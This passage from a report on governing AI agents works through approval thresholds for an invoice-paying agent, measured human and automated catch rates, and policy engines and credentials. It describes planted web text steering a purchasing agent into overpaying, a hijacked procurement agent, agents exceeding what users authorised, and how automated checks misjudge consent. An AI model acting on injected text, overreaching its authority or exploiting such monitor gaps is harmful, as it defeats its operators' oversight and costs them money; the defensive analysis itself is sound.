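- Limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a chosen amount.

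The checkpoint for unusual behaviour usefully adds to the six factors because it compares an action with what normally happens. An invoice for three times a supplier's usual amount would need review even if invoices of that size were routine for other suppliers. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when the approver is unreachable.

Dayos, an automation firm, replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. It scored every type of request on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It put about 60% of requests, including password resets, in a tier where the agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security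 changes.

It makes sense to ask whether review is realistic, because an approval step that nobody has time to carry out protects nothing. The bottom tier, which includes password resets, is harder to defend. Dayos calls the actions in this tier fully reversible, but although staff can reset a password again, they can't undo what an impostor read in the meantime. Confirmation wouldn't stop an impostor either, because the user who confirms the action is the one who requested it.

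Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director approves one set of limits instead of every payment. The total can be right even when money is going to the wrong account, so the payroll process also cross-checks account details.

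If IMDA's list of irreversible actions were applied literally, a person would have to approve all 10,000 of the manufacturer's monthly payments. The framework states that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount. It does not explain how to choose that amount.

### When a review pays for itself

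A simple calculation gives a first estimate. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes through, *r* the cost of one review, and *d* the gate's catch rate (the share of harmful actions reaching the gate that it stops).

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the company pays *r* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average, because the gate misses some harmful actions. The review is cheaper when

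*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*, or equivalently *L* > *r* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose that 0.5% of the invoice agent's actions are harmful, that clerks catch half of the harmful actions they review, and that a review costs €3 (all illustrative figures). A review is worth its cost when the amount at risk is above a threshold of 3 / (0.005 × 0.5) = €1,200. Reviewing a €400 payment would save only €1 on average, so the payment goes through without review. Reviewing a change of bank details that puts €60,000 at risk would save €150 on average, so the change needs approval. Checking bank details takes longer than checking an invoice, but even at €10 a review the threshold would only rise to €4,000.

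Lonkar derives an equivalent rule for fields that software reads from financial documents, but replaces the catch rate with the probability of error after review, which accounts for mistakes that reviewers introduce. If a clerk makes as many correct invoices wrong as they fix, review doesn't reduce the number of errors and isn't justified, however large the loss from an error would be.

The manufacturer may not have enough clerks to do every review that would save money. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of reviews available, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving and skip any case where that saving is negative. The manufacturer would rank its actions by *p* × *d* × *L* − *r* and work down the list.

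Both *r* and *d* can change with workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay to other tasks in the cost of a review, so *r* rises when clerks are busy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive. If a heavier load cut the clerks' catch rate from 50% to 25%, the threshold would double to €2,400. A manager who lowers the threshold to be safe could therefore weaken protection for the largest payments.

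### Where the rule fails, and what to add

#### Rare catastrophic losses

The rule works with averages, so it treats a certain loss of €1 the same as a one-in-ten-million chance of losing €10 million, even if the larger loss would bankrupt the company. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a second test. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a loss above a set size is below a limit.

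The rule also determines only whether a review is worth its cost, not whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In the bank-details example, the gate misses half of the harmful changes, which leaves an expected loss of €150 per change, or €22,500 a month at 150 changes a month.

Two-person approval reduces this remainder. A second reviewer with the same catch rate, working independently, would save another €75 per change. The gain will be smaller if the second reviewer sees the first approval and trusts it, so the two should use different evidence. For example, one could phone the supplier while the other checks the account name with the bank.

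For some actions, an outright ban is better than an approval requirement. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes that agents managing live systems may read freely and make changes with approval, but may not delete anything. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes an invoice-checking agent that cannot change supplier master data at all, and cannot release payments above a threshold without approval. A ban causes little disruption where the action is rare, because a clerk can do it by hand.

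#### Harms without a price

If the company guessed that leaking a supplier's home address costs €5,000, the formula's answer would be no better than that guess. Lonkar recommends expressing harm in money only where evidence supports the estimate, and using ranked severity classes elsewhere.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an escalation rule that doesn't require putting a price on every harm. The agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so even a confident agent has to ask before doing something irreversible. For the invoice agent, the list should also include actions that have legal effect or disclose personal data.

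#### An unknown error rate

The threshold depends heavily on *p*. With the other figures unchanged, it is €6,000 if 0.1% of actions are harmful and €300 if 2% are.

An error-free record narrows the range of plausible error rates slowly. Lonkar shows that if *n* independent cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After a month of 150 changes of bank details without an error, the true rate could still be almost 2%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the manufacturer would need 598 error-free cases, or about four months of changes. To show that it is below 0.1%, it would need about 2,995. Even those numbers are too low if the cases resemble one another, as invoices from one supplier's template do.

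Fraud makes *p* even harder to estimate because fraudsters adapt. If they learn that nobody reviews payments below €1,200, they will send invoices for €1,150. The manufacturer can make this harder by also reviewing a random sample of small payments.

A delay gives people time to stop the loss whatever *p* is, but it helps only if the system notifies someone who could object or someone is assigned to check. The 48-hour hold on the first payment to a new account works best if the system also writes to the supplier at its old address, so that the real supplier can object.

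#### Small actions that add up

The rule can still hold when small losses add up to a large one. If the agent makes 8,000 payments of €400 each in a month, the expected loss is €16,000. Reviewing them all would cost €24,000 and save €8,000, so the company should still let them through without review.

The rule fails when the errors have a common cause. If the agent misreads a discount rule and overpays 3,000 invoices by €20 each, the company loses €60,000, even though each overpayment is far below the threshold. A clerk who found the mistake in one invoice could prevent the rest, so reviewing that invoice would be worth far more than €20.

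Darapaneni and colleagues describe an invented purchasing agent with a limit on each order. Text planted on a vendor's web page tells it to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and it places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They express the problem as a cost per action,

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* the extent to which errors spread. If errors do not spread and *h* is below *c*, the cheapest policy is to review nothing. If *β* is 1.5 and *h* is 80% of *c*, the cheapest policy leaves only 8% of actions unreviewed. The model assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated its parameters. It is useful mainly as a warning that a modest amount of spreading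 can reverse the answer.

Cumulative caps limit the damage. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* caps how much each agent can spend and how many changes it can make in a period. A weekly cap per vendor would probably have stopped the forty orders early. It would not detect €20 overpayments spread over hundreds of suppliers, which is another reason to review a random sample.

### Levels for the invoice agent

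*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts such rules in a fixed order. The system first blocks banned actions, then allows those on the low-risk list, and sends everything else, including actions nobody foresaw, to a person for approval.

The table below applies this order to the invoice agent, using ExxonMobil's permitted levels. A3 covers actions both with and without approval, so the table shows which applies. All limits, owners and dates are illustrative.

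Small payments go through without approval, but they count towards caps and wait until the next afternoon so that a clerk can cancel them. The agent may only suggest edits to a purchase order, even though edits are reversible, because the clerk checks the invoice against the order. At A3, the agent could edit the order to match any invoice. The date for bank details allows four months from January for about 600 changes to accumulate.

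| Action | Permitted level | Limits and gate | Owner | Reconsider on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | A3, no approval | Only the supplier concerned; no bulk export | IT security manager | 1 December 2027 |
| Match an invoice to an order | A3, no approval | A clerk checks 50 random matches a week | Head of accounts payable | 1 June 2027 |
| Ask a supplier about a mismatch | A3, no approval | Standard wording, sent to the address on file | Head of accounts payable | 1 June 2027 |
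| Send a supplier any other message | A3, with approval | A clerk approves the text and the recipient | Head of accounts payable | 1 June 2027 |
| Pay up to €1,200 | A3, no approval | Matched invoice; account unchanged for 90 days; release the next afternoon; caps of €3,000 per supplier per week and €200,000 a day in total; random sample reviewed | Treasurer | 1 March 2027 |
| Pay more than €1,200, or exceed a cap | A3, with approval | One clerk; two people above €50,000 | Treasurer | 1 June 2027 |
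| Change a supplier's bank details | A3, with approval | One person phones the number on file, another checks the name with the bank; notice to the old address; first payment held for 48 hours | Head of accounts payable | 3 May 2027 |
| Edit a purchase order | A2, advice only | The buyer who placed the order makes the edit | Head of purchasing | 1 September 2027 |
| Reject an invoice or suspend a supplier | A2, advice only | A purchasing manager decides after reading the contract | Head of purchasing | 1 September 2027 |
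| Edit a supplier's contact details | Banned | The agent's login lacks the permission | Finance director | 1 December 2027 |
| Delete any record | Banned | The agent's login lacks the permission | Finance director | 1 December 2027 |

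## How well human and automated approval works

The approval rule for the invoice agent assumed that clerks catch half of the harmful actions they review. That catch rate was a guess, and every threshold depends on it. In 2026 several groups measured the share of harmful actions that people and automated checks stop. People stopped from about 5% to 76%, depending mostly on what they saw and how many requests they had already handled.

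### Before the action, after it, or only on a signal

A company can check an action before it happens, after it happens, or only when something about it looks risky.

With approval before action, every action of a given kind waits for a decision. The manufacturer uses this for changes to bank details. With review after action, the agent acts first and someone checks the result later, as when a clerk checks 50 random invoice matches a week. This is a detective control, so it suits actions that staff can reverse easily. With escalation on a risk signal, software lets ordinary actions through and holds those that break a rule or that a model flags as suspicious, such as a payment of three times the supplier's usual amount. This saves the most reviewer time, but nobody reviews a harmful action that doesn't trigger the signal.

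Darapaneni and colleagues give the usual names for the person's position. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Products often combine these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers in OpenAI's browser agent Operator. The agent requires confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk operations.

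*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a company should explicitly assign a kind of oversight to transfers, deletions, permission changes and outside messages, though not necessarily the same kind to each. Without such a decision, people choose their own checks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people set limits in advance, watch the agent work or review the result afterwards, and that their scrutiny varies with trust, the importance of the task and time pressure. The effect of time pressure is worrying because a clerk's invoices are no safer when the clerk is rushed.

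### How supervision changes with experience

Usage data show that people rely less on approval as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with the public interface that other firms use to access its models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

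That is plausible, but Anthropic mentions other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for manual approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. Not every interruption prevented a mistake, either. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

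The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures have several limits:

- Claude did the classifying, and it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound.
- The researchers saw single tool calls, not whole tasks. They could not see reviews that happened later in a customer's own systems, or reliably tell real work from tests.
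- The data come from one provider over a few months, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls.

The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to finance. If the invoice agent made ten tool calls per invoice and one released a payment (illustrative figures), 10% of its calls would be hard or impossible to reverse.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Usage data can't show how many harmful actions people let through. Anthropic tested this directly in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic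 then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated permission check, on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
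| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both human and automated approval would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. A second approval step adds little if it mostly stops the same commands as the first.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many similar requests. Some of the drop could have another cause, since Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often.

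Anthropic reports that, in real use, users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% is weaker evidence of careless approval than it may seem, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The 39% suggests that people read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one because it is not what they wanted, without having looked for danger.

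In another comparison, a model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Unlike the testers, these users had real projects at stake, but Anthropic did not assign them to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

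### How the automated check sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check, and so do narrow commands that the user has chosen to always allow. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because version control lets people review and undo them. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a model for approval.

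That model works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves a person again.

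In the March 2026 test, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4% but let through more of the dangerous actions. The full check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. It treated something the user had said as permission without establishing whether it covered that particular action. The same error could easily occur in an accounts department. A clerk who writes "sort out this supplier's account" may mean the unpaid invoices, but a check could treat this as permission to change the account number.

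Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and says it should not simply take the place of a person's careful checks where critical infrastructure is at stake. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that a similar check in Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. They give no catch rate, so we can tell from their figures that the check rarely interrupts users, but not how much protection it provides.

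### Objections, and evidence from outside coding

Anthropic ran the August experiment, sells the product that performed best in it, and published the result to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a developer's commentary on the announcement, accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps, although the August data cover only Claude Code.

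A second objection is that the testers had no stake in the outcome. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount signs that it is wrong, somewhat supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. A treasurer responsible for the company's money may therefore do considerably better than 13.6%.

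But people with something at stake do not always pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because such reports include only failures, they cannot show how often review catches harmful actions.

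Probably the most important objection is that ordinary clicking is not careful review, and independent experiments outside coding help to answer it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests in email, document and procurement tasks. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the tool is permitted, so only the file's history shows that the request is wrong.

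Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
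| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, because the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and a clerk who sees one unsafe request in two hundred would probably be less alert.

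Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and participants blocked 53.9% of them and approved the rest. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they later approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests referred to them.

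Some of Yan's overreach was harmless. One action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow. The results therefore reflect both inattention and people changing their minds about what they wanted.

Better displays can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that works through a web browser. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right.

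In these experiments, people who were paying attention did far better than Anthropic's testers. In the two experiments that tested approval decisions, attentive people still approved about 24% to 60% of unsafe or overreaching requests, depending on the design. None of the studies tested finance staff on their own company's payments.

### The invoice example with measured catch rates

The review threshold in the previous section's approval formula is *r* / (*p* × *d*). The table below varies only the catch rate and keeps that section's illustrative figures: 0.5% of actions are harmful, a review costs €3, and a change of bank details puts €60,000 at risk.

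| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Review pays above | Expected loss left per bank-detail change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | €12,000 | €285 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | €4,400 | €259 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, short description | €1,300 | €165 |
| 50% | The earlier assumption | €1,200 | €150 |
| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | €790 | €73 |

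At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing a €2,000 payment costs more than it saves. Changes of bank details still need review, but approval removes only €41 of the €300 expected loss per change. At 150 changes a month, about €38,900 of expected loss would remain. A second clerk reviewing independently with the same catch rate would reduce the remaining expected loss per change only from €259 to €224.

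Approval alone is not enough for bank details. The call to the supplier, the bank's name check and the 48-hour hold matter more because they add new evidence or time and do not depend on a clerk noticing something odd on a screen. The manufacturer should not respond by raising its limit to €4,400 and accepting poor review.

The table omits the 89% that Anthropic's check achieved because Anthropic built and tuned the check for coding. Nobody knows how well it would do on a forged letter about a new bank account.

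### Three positions on who should approve

Supporters of human approval for every consequential action can fairly argue that the worst figures come from a different situation, in which Anthropic's testers faced a stream of mostly harmless prompts. Hossain's volunteers, who saw few prompts and a clear statement of the consequence, stopped three-quarters of the unsafe requests. A person also knows things that are unavailable to any automated check, such as the company's plan to drop a supplier. Most of the automated check's failures involved questions of consent, which the person who gave the instruction can settle at once. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The case for human approval weakens as more actions are classed as consequential. If they include 10,000 payments a month, clerks will go back to approving requests out of habit.

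One argument for automated checks is that people often turn off prompts that annoy them. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. An automated check that misses 11% or even 17% is a large improvement on a bypassed one, and it is not subject to fatigue. Independent support comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose automated gate cut the number of test runs in which an agent did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 out of 120, and from 58 to 7 for a second agent. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks with the gate in place.

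But automated checks can fail in ways that are harder to notice. A check that misreads a certain phrase as consent will misread it every time, whereas a clerk's lapses are scattered. A check that shares a model with the agent may also miss the same problems the agent misses. Checks also depend on complete records. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the event data, their monitor's detection of violations that build up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%.

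False alarms are another drawback. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving an AI overseer a detailed account of another model's work cut its misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, that trade is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That might well be true for a change of bank details, but not for a query about a €20 mismatch.

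An AI that only advises avoids the approval problem because a person takes the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the strongest argument for this approach, although it is about oversight in general. It argues that supervising AI erodes people's skills, so they are least prepared for the rare cases in which they are most needed. A clerk who reads the supplier's letter and enters the new account number stays in practice. An agent without write access also cannot change 400 records overnight.

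People also follow bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two usual errors: following advice that is wrong, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the general public made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Those rates are low, perhaps because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. The larger drawback of an advisory agent is that people still have to do the work themselves, and with 10,000 invoices, avoiding that work is most of the reason to have an agent.

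The levels already set for the invoice agent combine all three positions, and the frequency of each action supports that split. Nobody can properly review thousands of small payments, but a person can carefully check 150 changes of bank details. Supplier suspensions are rare, so limiting the agent to advice on them leaves people little extra work.

### Gates that may work better

**Approving a plan.** A person can approve the whole plan once instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested an intermediate approach with 48 people, using a model to place a few checks within a long task at the points where they were predicted to save the most time. Tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. The study measured only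 time and preference, so it does not show that people would stop more harmful actions.

One weakness of plans is that a reasonable plan makes the result look reasonable. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found the fewest errors with the display that emphasised the agent's overall process. Software also has to hold the agent to the approved plan. A plan to update a supplier's record should name the record, the field and the new value, and the software should block any other action.

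Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Permission prompts fell by 84% after the company added a sandbox, where the agent can change files in its workspace but has no network access by default. The invoice agent could similarly draft and match freely in a working copy of the accounts, and need approval only when changes enter the real ones.

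People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily review them more carefully. The rule-writers in Yan's study saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved a larger share of the overreaching ones. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the oversight strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them. This supports removing dangerous options before anyone has to judge them.

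An approval prompt should state the effect of an action, not the name of a database command. The clerk should see "future payments to all 12 branches will go to this account, which we have never paid before" next to the original request. Rejecting should also take no more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The manufacturer could also have the clerk type the account number from the supplier's letter before seeing the agent's version. *Trusting the Tool* lists making people decide first among the measures that reduce over-reliance.

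**Limits on reviewer load.** If attention falls as sharply as in the August experiment, a clerk should not approve fifty requests in a row. The manufacturer might cap each clerk at 15 changes of bank details a day, spread over at least two sittings (illustrative figures). Requests above the cap would wait until the next day, since approving them automatically would remove the human check. Watching an agent work is also demanding. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they missed manipulative features of the websites more easily.

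### Measuring the catch rate with planted test cases

None of these designs measures how many harmful requests the manufacturer's own clerks catch, and real cases are too rare to measure it. If the company receives 150 change requests a month and 0.5% are harmful, it would take more than five years to receive 50 harmful ones, and it might never learn about those it missed.

A planted test case is a false request with a known right answer that a company inserts among the real ones. Anthropic's experiment essentially gave each person one planted case. If the manufacturer planted ten a month, it would have 50 results in five months, and checking them would take clerks about 100 minutes a month. If the clerks stopped 25 of the 50, their true catch rate would probably lie between 37% and 63%. If they stopped only seven, it would probably lie between about 7% and 26%, which is enough to show that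 the assumed 50% was wrong.

The details matter quite a lot:

- Someone outside accounts payable writes the cases and varies them, so that clerks do not learn to recognise a pattern.
- The payment system marks each case where the clerk cannot see it, and approval changes nothing.
- A few suppliers agree in advance to take part, so the test covers the phone call as well as the screen.
- Managers also count how often clerks reject requests that are known to be good. A clerk who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.
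- The automated check receives the same cases several times. Gomes and McPeak found that a check which allows a case on some runs and blocks it on others usually has an unclear rule.

Planted cases also affect the rate they are used to measure. With ten a month, planted requests would outnumber real harmful ones by about 13 to 1, and clerks who know this will check more carefully. The extra care improves protection, but the measured rate applies only while the tests continue.

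Asking clerks how carefully they review would be cheaper but much less reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily noticed defects that caused visible failures, but when the automatic checks passed anyway, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. In earlier interviews for the same study, one person said that discovering an AI had cited a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Telling a clerk immediately about a missed test case might have a similar effect, although the interviews could not show whether such renewed attention lasts.

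## Enforcing a level, raising it and withdrawing it

A supplier emails the manufacturer and asks it to pay future invoices into a new account. The permitted level for this action is A3 with approval. The agent may prepare the change, but one person has to phone the supplier and another has to check the account name with the bank before the agent can complete it. Software outside the model enforces this by checking the agent's identity, its credentials, the action and the running totals.

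### From request to execution

The agent first proves its identity. If it shared a clerk's login, nobody could later tell which of them had acted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing any agent that is not on a register of approved agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) adds a short-lived identity tied to the signature of the agent's current code and model. The system checks this identity at every critical operation, so an agent whose model had changed would fail.

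The US standards agency NIST also wants the agent's identity bound to that of the person or system operating it. Zheng and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's data-repair system does something similar by passing the user's identity through the supervisor agent to the tool. Detailed US guidance will take some time, as NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, is still soliciting comments on its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project, according to the project page.

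A request from a valid identity can still be illegitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

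Narrow credentials limit what such an attacker can reach. For the supplier's request, the agent gets a credential that lets it read only that supplier's file and write one draft, and that expires after 15 minutes (an illustrative figure). Changing the live record requires a separate credential, which the system creates only after both people have entered their results. That credential covers only that supplier and account number. The agencies recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. They also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.

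The tool call then goes to a policy engine, a program that compares each call with the company's rules before the call runs. In *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, the engine can allow a call, require confirmation or deny it. It applies absolute prohibitions before ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override a ban. The invoice agent's policy engine lets it draft the change, holds the call that would write the new account number to the live record until it is confirmed, and blocks edits to the supplier's phone number.

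The engine needs facts that the agent cannot invent. *NOMOS* (2026) takes them only from real tool results and the user's messages. If the invoice agent reported that a clerk had phoned the supplier, the engine would ignore the report and look for the clerk's entry. *ActGov* (2026) also considers where a value came from, since the same value may be harmless from a user and malicious from an untrusted email. Nearly all new account numbers come from outside, so refusing them would block legitimate changes, and the engine should instead hold each one until a clerk has phoned the supplier.

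Enforcing caps on value and volume requires a record of earlier actions. *Sapien* (2026) compares each proposed call with what the agent has already done in the task, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record shared by all agents. Without a shared record, two agents could each stay within the €200,000 daily limit and together pay out €400,000. The engine should also count each payment when allowing it, rather than when the bank confirms it, because otherwise two simultaneous payments could use the same remaining allowance.

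When *Sapien* refuses a call, it reports the failed condition to the agent. This helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it can also help a hijacked agent work out what to try next. The decisive conditions should therefore be ones the agent can't meet by itself, such as the clerk's phone call.

### Why a prompt is not enforcement

A policy engine makes a forbidden call fail even if the model decides to break the rule. If the manufacturer instead wrote "never change bank details without approval" in the agent's prompt, the model would probably comply most of the time. But *NOMOS* points out that this leaves compliance to the model's reasoning, and the same model also has to read the supplier's email, which may contain instructions of its own. PocketOS had written rules against destructive commands and still lost its database.

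Such checks can also improve the agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small programs that examine a call's arguments and the state of the database. Blocking calls that broke the rules raised task success in some cases, because a forbidden change can silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish.

The main drawback of fixed checks is that someone has to write and maintain the rules. *NOMOS* tries to reduce this work by compiling written policies into checks automatically. A language model can judge each call instead, but this is slower. *NOMOS* rebuilt one such system, which increased the average running time of simulated airline tasks by 74%, whereas a fixed check takes microseconds.

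*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* objects to model-based checks on principle, because they can decide the same case differently on different runs, which makes audit logs unverifiable. That seems too strict. Anthropic's automated check is a model, but it sits outside the agent, can block a call, and stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. Fixed rules suit amounts, account numbers and counts, while a model is more useful for questions nobody can write as a rule, such as whether a clerk's vague message gives consent.

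Fixed rules can also be wrong. If someone typed €12,000 instead of €1,200 as the payment limit, the engine would enforce the wrong limit every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules with scenarios written by independent authors and with mutation tests, which deliberately break a rule to check whether the other tests detect the error.

### What rollback and a stop switch require

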